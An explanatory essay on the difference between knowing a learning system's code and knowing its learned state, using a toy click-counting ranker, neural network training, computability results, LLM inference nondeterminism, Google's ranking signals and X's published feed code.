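# Knowing a deterministic system's algorithm versus knowing its learned state

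## What is the difference between a system's algorithm and its learned state?

A learning system is a computer program that changes its stored data in response to examples or user actions, and whose later behaviour depends on that data. Search engines that count clicks, programs that taught themselves Go and the neural networks behind chatbots are all learning systems. People write the code, sometimes in a few pages, but the program produces the stored data from the examples or actions it receives. In a large neural network, the stored data consists of billions of numbers.

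The makers of a neural network can explain exactly how they built it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. After training, the network contains millions of numbers. Researchers can inspect every one of them but cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writes that his company, Anthropic, does not know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words over others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise distinguishes the training rules that the company designs from the behaviours that emerge without being designed.

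A system is usually called opaque when a skilled person with full access to it still cannot follow its workings. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* focuses on this kind of opacity and sets aside cases where companies hide their code or users lack the training to read it.

### Systems with a stored state

A system is deterministic if its present state and its input fix both its output and its next state. Two functions describe it completely:

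output = g(state, input)

next state = f(state, input)

The state is everything stored in the system that can affect what it does from then on. The same input can therefore give different outputs at different times. A drinks machine that needs two coins does nothing visible after the first coin and releases a can after the second, though the coins are identical.

Programs that appear to choose at random are usually deterministic too. They take their numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which calculates each number from a stored one. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, so it determines all the later choices.

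In a learning system, the learning algorithm is the written rule for changing the system's stored state in response to data, and it is part of f. The fixed program, which corresponds to g, is the code that computes an output from an input and the stored state. Learning does not change this code. The learned state is everything the system has stored through learning, such as counts, an index, or network weights.

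### Two documents and a count of clicks

A program that ranks two documents, A and B, for each query can serve as a toy version of the click table that Google uses in ranking. Users see both documents and can click either. For each query, the program stores two counts, a and b, which start at zero. The learning algorithm adds 1 to a when someone clicks A and 1 to b when someone clicks B. The fixed program shows A on top if a ≥ b and B on top otherwise.

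Suppose the first three users click A, B, B. The counts go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the program now shows B. If the users had clicked A, A, B instead, the same code would have reached counts of (2, 1) and would now show A.

An answer table lists the top document for each query. With 1,000 queries, there are 2^1000 possible answer tables, or about 10^301. Users can produce any of them in at most 1,000 clicks, by clicking B once for each query where the table has B and clicking nothing for the others. So someone who knows the code but nothing about the clicks cannot rule out any table.

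We can still learn from the code alone how answers depend on clicks. For every query and every history, the program shows B if B has more clicks than A, and otherwise it shows A. A click on A never moves B to the top, and a click for one query never changes the answer to another. Before the first click, the program shows A for every query. The code therefore rules out certain combinations of history and answer, but it doesn't rule out either answer on its own. Predicting which answer the program will show also requires the past clicks or the current counts.

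The counts contain less information than the sequence of clicks. The click sequences ABB, BAB and BBA all end at (1, 2), so nobody can tell from the counts which one occurred. The loss is harmless for this program because the order of past clicks doesn't affect its future answers.

### What training puts into a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the units after it. The training data are examples, such as photographs with labels or stretches of text. The objective is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones; where a lower value is better, researchers call it the loss. Gradient descent is the standard learning algorithm. For each weight w it calculates how the loss L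 would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The computer applies this update to all the weights at once, for one batch of examples after another. The random seed typically determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

In the terms used above, the weights are the state, a batch of examples is the input, and gradient descent is f. Once training ends, the makers usually freeze the weights, after which the network only computes g.

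The code that trains a language model and the code that runs it can both be very short. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, in a single file of 200 lines of Python. The file includes the data set, the conversion of text into numbers, the network, the learning algorithm and the loops that train and run the model. It also sets the random seed to 42. Code that only runs a trained model can be even shorter. Carlini wrote such a program for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, in about 3,000 bytes of C. About 600 of those bytes define the network's architecture and about 300 load the weights from a file. The program contains no learning algorithm. With a different file of weights of the same shape, the same program will produce different text.

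The click program's code contains its method for reaching an answer, which is to look up two counts and compare them. The learned state only supplies the numbers. A neural network's fixed program, by contrast, consists of multiplication, addition and a few simple functions, whatever the task. The method these operations implement depends on the weights. The learned procedure is the method that the fixed program carries out because of what the learned state contains.

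In a small example from OpenAI, researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which left few connections to trace. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the most readable models, the researchers found a handful of connections that do this. The network first records single and double quotation marks in separate places. It then derives one signal for the presence of any quotation mark and another for its type, finds the opening mark earlier in the text, copies its type forward and predicts the matching mark. The models could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except these connections, but failed when only these connections were removed. Nobody had written this method down beforehand, and interpretability research tries to work out such procedures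 from the learned state. The models in this case were far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them are still unexplained.

### Two things called "the algorithm"

People who argue about whether someone understands "the algorithm" often mean different things by it. Creel, who distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of its code and of a particular run, notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns (the learned procedure). *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) counts a learning algorithm as interpretable when a person can trace its steps and understand how it arrives at a solution. By that definition, a learning algorithm can be interpretable even if nobody understands the model it produced or any of that model's predictions.

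There is some disagreement even about the learning algorithm. *Shedding Light* says deep neural networks fail its test, whereas Lillicrap and Kording think practitioners undeniably understand the code. They seem to have different things in mind. A single step of gradient descent is plain arithmetic, but for a large network nobody can work out on paper where a million such steps will end. By contrast, *Shedding Light* offers as its example of transparency ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line to data, in which a formula gives the final coefficients directly from the data.

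*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a legal study of hiring and lending, makes the same distinction in different terms. The "trainer" is the procedure that produces a "screener", which takes a job applicant's characteristics and returns a predicted outcome. The study argues that a screener cannot do "literally anything", as some people worry, because it follows mechanically once people have made the choices that go into the trainer.

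This is correct, but those choices include which past cases to learn from, which outcome to predict and which characteristics to make available, so the argument relies on the training data as well as the learning algorithm. Likewise, the click program's code alone allows all 2^1000 answer tables, and adding the clicks leaves only one. A person who has made all these choices may still not know what the screener contains. The study points out that where race, neighbourhood and school are correlated, the trainer will pick whichever of them predict best, so a screener that leaves out race may still use a proxy for it. Finding out which characteristics it uses requires inspecting the screener.

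### Four grades of knowledge

It helps to separate four things that an observer might know. In each case assume that the observer also has the fixed program.

| What the observer knows | In the click program | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm alone | A click adds 1 to a count | The gradient descent rule |
| Full training recipe | That rule and every click | That rule, the architecture, the objective, the data, the data order and the random seed |
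| Learned state | Both counts for every query | All the weights |
| Learned procedure | Look up two counts and compare | The method that the weights make the fixed program carry out |

A network's full training recipe determines its learned state. Anyone with the recipe and the same computing power can repeat the training and obtain the same weights, provided that the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order. People usually mean much less than this when they talk about knowing how a network was built. Amodei says developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. That list omits the actual examples, their order and the seed, which make up most of the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording remark that the architecture, objective and learning rule fit into small equations, but that nobody can convey the data to another person in any simple way.

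With the learned state, an observer can skip the training and run the fixed program on any input. The observer still needs the recipe to predict how the state will change. Someone who has only the counts (1, 2) and the fixed program knows that B is on top now, but not what the next click will do. Lillicrap and Kording similarly argue that a finished network's weights are of little use beyond the task it already performs, while its learning rule, architecture and objective help people who want to change it or build another.

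The learned state is also available only if somebody saved it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* limits its framework to cases where the trainer, the screener and the data are stored and open to inspection. In online search and advertising, new data arrive so fast that companies may not store enough to reconstruct the system as it was at a given moment.

### Predicting and explaining

Predicting an output means saying beforehand what it will be, while explaining it means saying why the system produced that output and not another. An observer with a copy of a network's weights can predict its answer to any question by running the copy first, but may still not know why the network gives that answer. Creel adds that on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, an explanation has to identify the parts of a mechanism and how they act on each other, so inputs and outputs alone are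 not enough.

Explanations also differ in the knowledge they draw on. Someone who has read the click program's code can explain that it shows B because it shows whichever document has more clicks. Someone who has seen the counts can explain that B has two clicks and A has one. Someone with the full history can add that the second and third users chose B. All three explanations are true, but they answer different questions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) makes a similar distinction. Understanding how a model functions overall may require knowing the learning algorithm's objective, whereas explaining a single decision requires examining the trained algorithm.

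A prediction about a system can be aggregate, concerning an average or overall quantity such as a network's mean error or a game program's win rate, or particular, concerning what the system does on one given input. Suppose that for each of the 1,000 queries 101 people click, and that each of them picks B with probability 0.6, independently of the others and of the order on the page. Then B ends up with more clicks for a given query about 98% of the time, and the program will show B for roughly 980 of the queries. An observer can predict this from the code and one statistical fact about the users, without seeing the counts. To identify the 20 or so queries for which A stays on top, the observer needs the counts, or the clicks from which to work them out.

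## Why can a deterministic system be hard to predict when its algorithm is known?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and is vast enough to do the calculations. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intellect, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

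Laplace's demon needs the laws, the complete state and the power to calculate, but a person who has read a system's code has only the laws. According to *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, predictability by humans and other finite agents has no logical connection with determinism. A deterministic system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its starting state soon grow large, while parts of a nondeterministic world may still be easy to predict. Knowing that a system is deterministic is still useful, because any uncertainty about its next output must then come from something the observer lacks, which we can try to identify.

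### When the state is missing

In *Understanding Understanding* (2003), the physicist Heinz von Foerster calls a machine trivial if a given input always produces the same output. His example turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A, so an observer can work out the whole machine in four trials. A non-trivial machine has an inner state that changes as it operates, so it may turn A into B now and into D later. The drinks machine that needs two coins and the click program are both non-trivial.

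Von Foerster counts the possible machines of each kind. With n symbols there are n^n trivial machines, or 256 for four letters. A non-trivial machine with z states has one input-output table for each state, which gives n^(n·z) possibilities. For four letters and 24 states that is 4^96, about 6.3 × 10^57. With 256 states, one for every possible table, it is 2^2048, or about 3 × 10^616 (the book prints 10^620). These counts are too low because they omit the rule for which state comes next. Including it raises the count for 24 states to about 10^190, though many of those machines differ only in their state labels.

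Von Foerster's machine is hard to work out because the observer can neither see nor choose its state. If the observer could set the state at will, 96 tests would reveal all the machine's outputs, one for each of four letters in each of 24 states. Von Foerster concludes that nobody can find out how such a machine works, because an observer who had checked one candidate every microsecond since the world began would still not have finished. But the observer doesn't have to check candidates one at a time, since each output rules out every candidate that would have produced a different one.

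*Enigmatic mechanisms*, a later reply to von Foerster, shows that his non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used in the Second World War. Polish and British codebreakers could never have tried all of Enigma's settings, but they read its messages because they knew how the machine worked and could often guess part of a message. So the number of possibilities measures how much an observer doesn't know at the start, but not how hard it is to find out.

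In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for some machines, no experiment from outside is certain to reveal which state the machine started in, even if the observer knows its complete rule and no two of its states behave alike. This is true even of some tiny machines, such as the following one, which has two buttons and a lamp.

| Starting state | Lamp after the red button | Lamp after the green button | Next state |
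|---|---|---|---|
| P | Off | Off | P |
| Q | Off | On | P |
| R | On | On | P |

Suppose the observer presses red and the lamp stays off. The machine started in P or Q, but it is now in P either way, so no later press can reveal which. If the observer presses green instead and the lamp lights, the machine started in Q or R, and again no later press can reveal which. Two copies of the machine in the same starting state would solve the problem, because the observer could press red on one and green on the other, then combine the results.

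In this example the loss does not hinder prediction, because after one press the observer knows that the machine is in P and can predict everything it will do from then on. More generally, for any finite machine whose rule is known and whose states all behave differently, some series of inputs will reveal which state the machine ends up in. Prediction is harder when the rule is unknown. Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, because another machine with more states could always have given the same answers and would behave differently on the next input.

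An outsider who knows the click program's code but not its counts is in a similar position. A query shows which document is on top. To find out how far B is ahead, the outsider can click A repeatedly until A moves to the top, but those clicks change the counts. No experiment can distinguish counts of (1, 2) from counts of (101, 102), because the program will always give the same answers in both cases. The company that runs the program can read the counts from memory, while the outsider is limited to the experiments the page allows.

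### How much of the state is in the code?

An argument about description lengths shows how far someone who has only a system's code can work out its state.

Let K(x) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x. Mathematicians call this number the Kolmogorov complexity of x. If training is deterministic, the learned state s is

s = A(D, r)

where A is the training program, including the architecture and the objective, D is the data in the order of use, and r is the random seed. One way to print s is to write a program that contains the shortest descriptions of A, D and r, followed by a few instructions to unpack them, run A on D and r, and print the result. The shortest program that prints s cannot be longer than this one, so

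K(s) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(r) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions, which are the same for every network and every data set. The inequality can also be written as

K(D) ≥ K(s) − K(A) − K(r) − c

If the learned state takes far more bits to describe than the code and seed, nearly all of the extra information must have come from the data.

The click program has 2^1000 possible answer tables for 1,000 queries. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by a program that short. With a million queries, almost every table would need about a million bits, while the click program's code would hardly change. The learning algorithm alone determines very little of the table, because the clicks supply almost all the information.

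A learned state can have a short description even when its file is large. Before training starts, a network's weights may be 100 million random-looking numbers, but a few lines of code and a seed, typically 32 or 64 bits long, generate all of them. Changing only the seed produces different weights. The description can also be short after training. A program that learns a game only by playing against itself takes in no outside examples, so if its training is deterministic, its entire learned state has a description no longer than the code (including the rules of the game) and the seed.

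Yet nobody can read the code of such a program and say what its weights will be. K measures the length of a description and ignores the time needed to unpack it. A few pages of code may describe billions of weights exactly, but the only known way to find those weights may be to carry out the whole training run. So someone can use the full training recipe to predict the state only if they have the resources to train the network again.

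### Is there a faster way than running the system?

For some learning problems there is. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 5)²/2. The slope of the loss is w − 5, so with a step size of 0.1 each step of gradient descent removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 5. If w starts at 0, then after t steps

w = 5 × (1 − 0.9^t)

After 100 steps, w is about 4.9999. A formula gives this value without working through the 99 steps before it, and a million steps would be no harder. Nobody knows a comparable formula for a large neural network.

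In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through almost as many steps of calculation as the systems themselves. He contrasts this with chaos theory, which had already shown that a forecaster needs the complete starting conditions as well as the rules. Even a forecaster who had both would still need to do that much calculation to predict an irreducible system.

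Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and all the cells change together according to a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram numbered them. Under rule 110, a cell that holds 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and a cell that holds 1 keeps it unless both neighbours also hold 1. From a single 1, with zeros everywhere else, the first rows are:

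```
00001
00011
00111
01101
11111
```

The pattern keeps growing to the left, and for a long time regular stretches mix with irregular ones. Under rule 170, by contrast, every cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so we can find a cell's value after a million steps just by looking a million places to the right in the first row.

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, which means that, given a suitable first row, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later proved that predicting it is P-complete. This means that if someone found a way to divide the work among many processors and finish vastly sooner than a step-by-step simulation, a similar speedup would be possible for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

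Irreducibility is mostly a conjecture. Wolfram writes that the behaviour of his complicated example "appears" to be irreducible, and that a significant shortcut begins to seem implausible as one looks at the pictures. But some automata produce intricate patterns for which mathematicians have simple formulas. Universality doesn't prove that the behaviour from a given first row is irreducible either. Rule 110 is universal, yet anyone can tell from the rule that a row of zeros will stay a row of zeros forever.

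Modest speedups are also always possible. A cell's value ten steps ahead depends on 21 cells of the present row, so a computer with a table of 2^21 entries, about two million, can jump ten steps at a time. Wolfram's claim has to be about larger speedups that grow with the length of the forecast.

### Giving up the details

Wolfram's argument concerns exact forecasts. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), reply that in practice people only want coarse information, and that an irreducible system can be predictable at that level. They took cellular automata from each of Wolfram's classes, grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with one new cell and looked for a rule that governs the new cells.

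*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) sets out the test that the new rule must pass. A forecaster can simplify the first row and then apply the new rule, or can run the original automaton and simplify the row at the end. Both routes must give the same result. If F is the original rule, G the new one, C the simplification and k the number of original steps that one new step replaces, then

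C(F^k(row)) = G(C(row))

In one simple cellular automaton, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1. Suppose the cells are grouped into pairs, and a pair is "on" if it contains at least one 1. After two steps, a pair is on exactly when it or a neighbouring pair was on at the start. This rule fully predicts which pairs will be on, without requiring anyone to know which cell in a pair held the 1.

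This automaton was easy to predict anyway, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact rules of this kind for automata believed to be irreducible. One of them, Rule 110, became a much simpler, predictable system.

*Prediction* (2010) makes the same point about the air in an office. Each cubic metre contains more than 10^25 molecules, and nobody can follow one molecule's path beyond a few collisions, but the air's temperature and pressure are easy to forecast.

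A simplification can throw away everything of interest. If C turns every block into the same symbol, the test succeeds for any automaton, but the forecast is worthless. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that informative simplifications exist for the automata they studied, but nobody has a general way to tell which other systems have one. The click program has one. The earlier forecast that B will be on top for roughly 980 of 1,000 queries is informative even though it leaves out which queries those are.

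### The halting problem and finite machines

People sometimes cite theorems of computer science to argue that nobody can predict what a program will do from its code. The best known concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program. Suppose such a method, H, existed. Someone could then write a program T that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. T then loops forever if p would stop and stops if p would loop. When T receives its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

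Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, suppose a method could decide whether any given program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P stops, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for the other properties.

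Both theorems are about methods that must work for every program. They don't rule out proving things about particular programs, and we can prove a good deal about the click program. The theorems also assume a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. For this reason, Rabin and Scott thought in 1959 that the Turing machine was too general to model actual computers accurately, and they studied machines with a finite number of states instead.

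The halting problem can be solved for a deterministic machine with finite memory. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states. Without further input, within 2^b steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. An observer can therefore find out whether it halts by running it for 2^b steps. But for 300 bits, 2^b is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a laptop has billions of bits.

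The limit on predicting finite systems, including neural networks, is therefore the amount of computation required. Working out what a known network will do with one input doesn't take much, since the fixed program performs a limited number of operations for each word. Proving something about every possible input to the same network may be infeasible.

### Are language models deterministic?

So far, we have assumed that the same state and input give the same output. But chatbot users often get different answers to the same question.

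Some of the unpredictability is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the software then picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. These choices normally come from a pseudo-random generator, so a fixed seed should make them repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option to set a seed for each request in SGLang, a program for running language models.

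At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so chance should play no part. Thinking Machines, an AI laboratory, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

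The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If we add 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtract 10^20, a computer returns 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

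Thinking Machines disagree with the many engineers who had assumed that the order varies because a graphics processor's many cores finish their work at unpredictable times. When they repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one, the results matched to the last bit. They also note that the calculations a language model does to produce text almost never depend on which core finishes first.

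They trace the variation to batches. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Each core can compute a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits long sums into parts and combines the parts afterwards. This changes the order of the additions and hence the rounding. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the texts diverge.

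The server is still deterministic, since the same weights and the same batch give the same outputs. In the formula output = g(state, input), the input is the whole batch, but each user sees only their own request. The behaviour looks random to the user because it also depends on other people's requests.

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the basic operations so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, it split long sums into parts of a fixed size, whereas the standard software varies their size to keep the cores busy. With the new operations, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the operations ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS later built the same operations into SGLang and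 reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with about 62% for the improved version from Thinking Machines.

This repeatability holds only for one setup, since a different processor or software version may round differently. Training is also harder to repeat than use. A common routine in language model training adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish, and versions that avoid this require more computation. Anyone who wants to recover a network's weights by repeating its training recipe has to control these details as well.

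With the fix in place, an observer who has seen one completion about Feynman can predict the other 999, because the model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. For a prompt that nobody has tried, the observer still has to run the model to find out whether it will write "Queens" or "New York City".

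## What does the code of a search engine or social media feed reveal about its results?

PageRank, the formula on which Google built its first search engine, ranks web pages by the links between them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, published it in 1998, so anyone can calculate its scores for a small web by hand. A link from page q to page p counts as a vote for p. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more, and a page with several links divides its vote equally among them. In its usual form the formula is

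PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and the sum covers every page q that links to p. The number d, called the damping factor, is usually 0.85. Imagine someone who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is the share of time that this person spends there in the long run.

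Take a web of three pages in which A links to B, B links to A, and C links to A. Each page has one link, and (1 − d)/N is 0.05, so

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(B) + PR(C))

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)

PR(C) = 0.05

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives PR(A) = 0.135 + 0.7225 × PR(A), so the scores are about 0.486 for A, 0.464 for B and 0.05 for C. If C's owner changes the page's only link to point to B, A and B swap scores and B ranks first. The formula is the same, but the stored link graph, which a search engine collects by visiting pages, has changed.

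The formula treats all pages alike. If two pages swap all their incoming and outgoing links, they also swap scores, and redirecting C's link has exactly this effect on A and B. Someone who knows only the formula therefore has no reason to expect either page to score higher than the other. But they can tell that a page without incoming links always gets (1 − d)/N, the lowest possible score, and that C's owner cannot improve C's score by changing where C links.

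### Google's signals

PageRank is now a small part of Google's ranking, and much of what the public knows about the rest comes from an antitrust case. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 the court considered remedies, including requiring Google to share search data with competitors. Two Google engineers explained the ranking system in calls with James Allan, a computer scientist and expert witness in the case. The US Department of Justice published redacted notes of both calls, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) and *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Lawyers took part in the calls, and Google had reason to stress how easily competitors could copy its work from its data, because this was an argument against having to share the data.

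Google ranks pages by signals, numbers that measure something about a page or how well it matches a query. According to Nayak, Google uses more than 100 raw signals and combines them into a few top-level ones, each a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. A further calculation turns these into one final score. Engineers design each signal so that its effect on the ranking always goes in the same direction. Someone who knows this can predict that raising a helpful signal will not lower a page's score if nothing else changes, but cannot predict which page will come first.

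Kim described two of the top-level signals, topicality and quality. Topicality measures how relevant a page is to the query, using the links that point to it, the words on it and how long earlier users stayed there before returning to the results. Quality measures how trustworthy a page is and mostly stays the same from one query to another. One input to quality is PageRank, which Kim described as a measure of distance from a known good source. The formula published in 1998 contains no such sources, so what Google now calls PageRank seems to differ from it.

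Kim said that Google hand-crafts almost all its signals. Engineers look at data, choose a curve, often an S-shaped sigmoid, and work out the value at which it should rise. They sometimes pick the midpoint themselves, but for most signals they run a regression, a statistical method that fits the curve to data about pages, clicks and human raters' judgements. So even a hand-crafted signal gets many of its numbers from data, though people choose its form and can understand what each number does.

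Kim said engineers work this way so that they know what to fix if anything breaks. He said Microsoft, by contrast, uses machine learning to build very complex ranking systems that are hard to repair, and he thought deep learning (the use of large neural networks) had made the problem worse. This is a Google engineer's opinion of a competitor, and the notes contain no evidence from Microsoft. But the general point is plausible, because an engineer who can see each signal separately can find the one that produced a bad result.

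Nayak demonstrated this on the call by searching for "james allan umass" and opening an internal debugging display. It showed how Google had interpreted the query, for example by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" and allowing for the spelling "Allen". It also listed the ten results with their final scores and their scores on every top-level signal, and it could compare any two results signal by signal. An engineer can use this display to explain why one page ranked above another for this query. The explanation uses the stored data as well as the code, since the scores depend on both.

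Navboost, one of Google's signals, is the real counterpart of the click program. Nayak described it as a lookup table that links queries to documents and contains counts of what users did. It measures how often users click each document for each query, separately for different locations and device types. It covers only the most recent 13 months, so a document's count can fall because old clicks expire, whereas the click program counts every click forever.

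The learning rule can still reveal a problem when the counts are unknown. An early Google signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often they saw it. But people click the top link more often partly because it is at the top, so the signal would have reinforced whatever order already existed. Nayak's example was the query "currency conversion", for which the first result might be reasonable but no better than the second. A Google engineer modified the signal to account for position. The click program has the same flaw. Someone who knows the code, and knows that every user clicks whichever document is on top, can predict that A will collect all the clicks and B will never reach the top for any query.

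Google also has signals that are learned rather than hand-crafted by engineers. RankBrain and DeepRank are neural networks, and DeepRank is based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A third, RankEmbed, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and compares them, giving texts with similar meanings a high score. Nayak said RankEmbed is extremely fast and works well for common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. A table of scores shows how much a learned signal contributed to a result but not why the network gave that score. Google has tried to reduce this problem. According to Nayak, its engineers found they could break DeepRank's output down into parts that resembled traditional signals, and combining these with the traditional signals improved the results.

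### Copying a ranking from its results

Some leaked internal Google documents name components of the ranking system. Kim said that the documents lack the detail needed to reconstruct the ranking, because they leave out the curves and thresholds, but that the data would likely contain enough.

A signal's effect on ranking can depend heavily on a threshold. Suppose a signal turns a measurement x into a score with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(m − x)), where m is the midpoint, and two pages have measurements of 2 and 4. If m is 3, their scores are about 0.27 and 0.73, a difference that could easily decide the ranking. If m is 10, both scores are below 0.003 and the signal hardly matters. A document that gives only the signal's name and the type of curve doesn't reveal m, but someone with enough examples of measurements and their scores could work it out.

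Nayak went further and said that even a few hundred pairs of queries and results would let a competitor approximate certain signals and use them to train a model. In his view, competitors could come close to Google's ranking without any of its signals by using distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Distillation is a third way to predict a ranking, besides learning how the ranking works and obtaining its stored data, and it requires only examples of queries and their results.

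A few example rankings might reveal a lot about a search engine's unknown weights. Suppose the engine scores pages as x + w·y, where x measures how well the words match and y measures the links to the page. A competitor can measure x and y but doesn't know w. For one query, a page with x = 3 and y = 1 ranks above a page with x = 1 and y = 2. Then 3 + w is more than 1 + 2w, so w is less than 2. For another query, a page with x = 1 and y = 2 ranks above a page with x = 2 and y = 1, so w is more than 1. So w is between 1 and 2, and each further well-chosen comparison can halve the range.

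This works because w is the same for every query, whereas the counts in a click table for one query may not help predict those for another. A competitor with a few hundred examples could learn how much weight clicks carry, but not which documents users clicked for a query outside the examples. A copy is likely to do better on average, or on common queries, than on a particular rare one. Even RankEmbed, which Google trained on a one-month sample of its own search data, does worse on rare queries.

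Nayak's claim covered only "certain" signals, and the notes include no experiment in which anyone made such a copy. Given Google's position in the case, a few hundred pairs is probably an optimistic estimate. Even a good copy would only help with prediction, because an explanation of how it ranks pages might not be true of Google's system.

### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its For You feed, which selects and orders posts for each user. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the first release, in 2023, as highly redacted and incomplete. The repository, *the algorithm*, has build files for most components but not for the whole system. Twitter left out the training data and the trained ranking model.

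Twitter did publish the scoring weights, which determine how much each kind of reaction counts towards a post's score. These are separate from the weights inside a neural network. A reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Negative feedback such as "not interested" also had a large weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* concluded from this that users can improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want. But it warned that platforms often change such weights, and Twitter had already updated the published file once.

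In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The release on 20 January described a new system built around Phoenix, a neural network based on Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. xAI's guide to the published files, *Phoenix* (2026), calls them "example code". X withheld the scoring weights this time, citing security. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that Phoenix's internal parameters and the training data were also missing.

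The next large update came on 15 May. Bessi (2026), who writes a newsletter on machine learning, counted more than 18,000 added lines and described the change as a move from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the update included a small trained version of Phoenix with two layers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. People could now run the whole process of finding and ranking posts without first training a model. But this small model has different weights from the one X uses, so we cannot use its rankings to determine what X would show.

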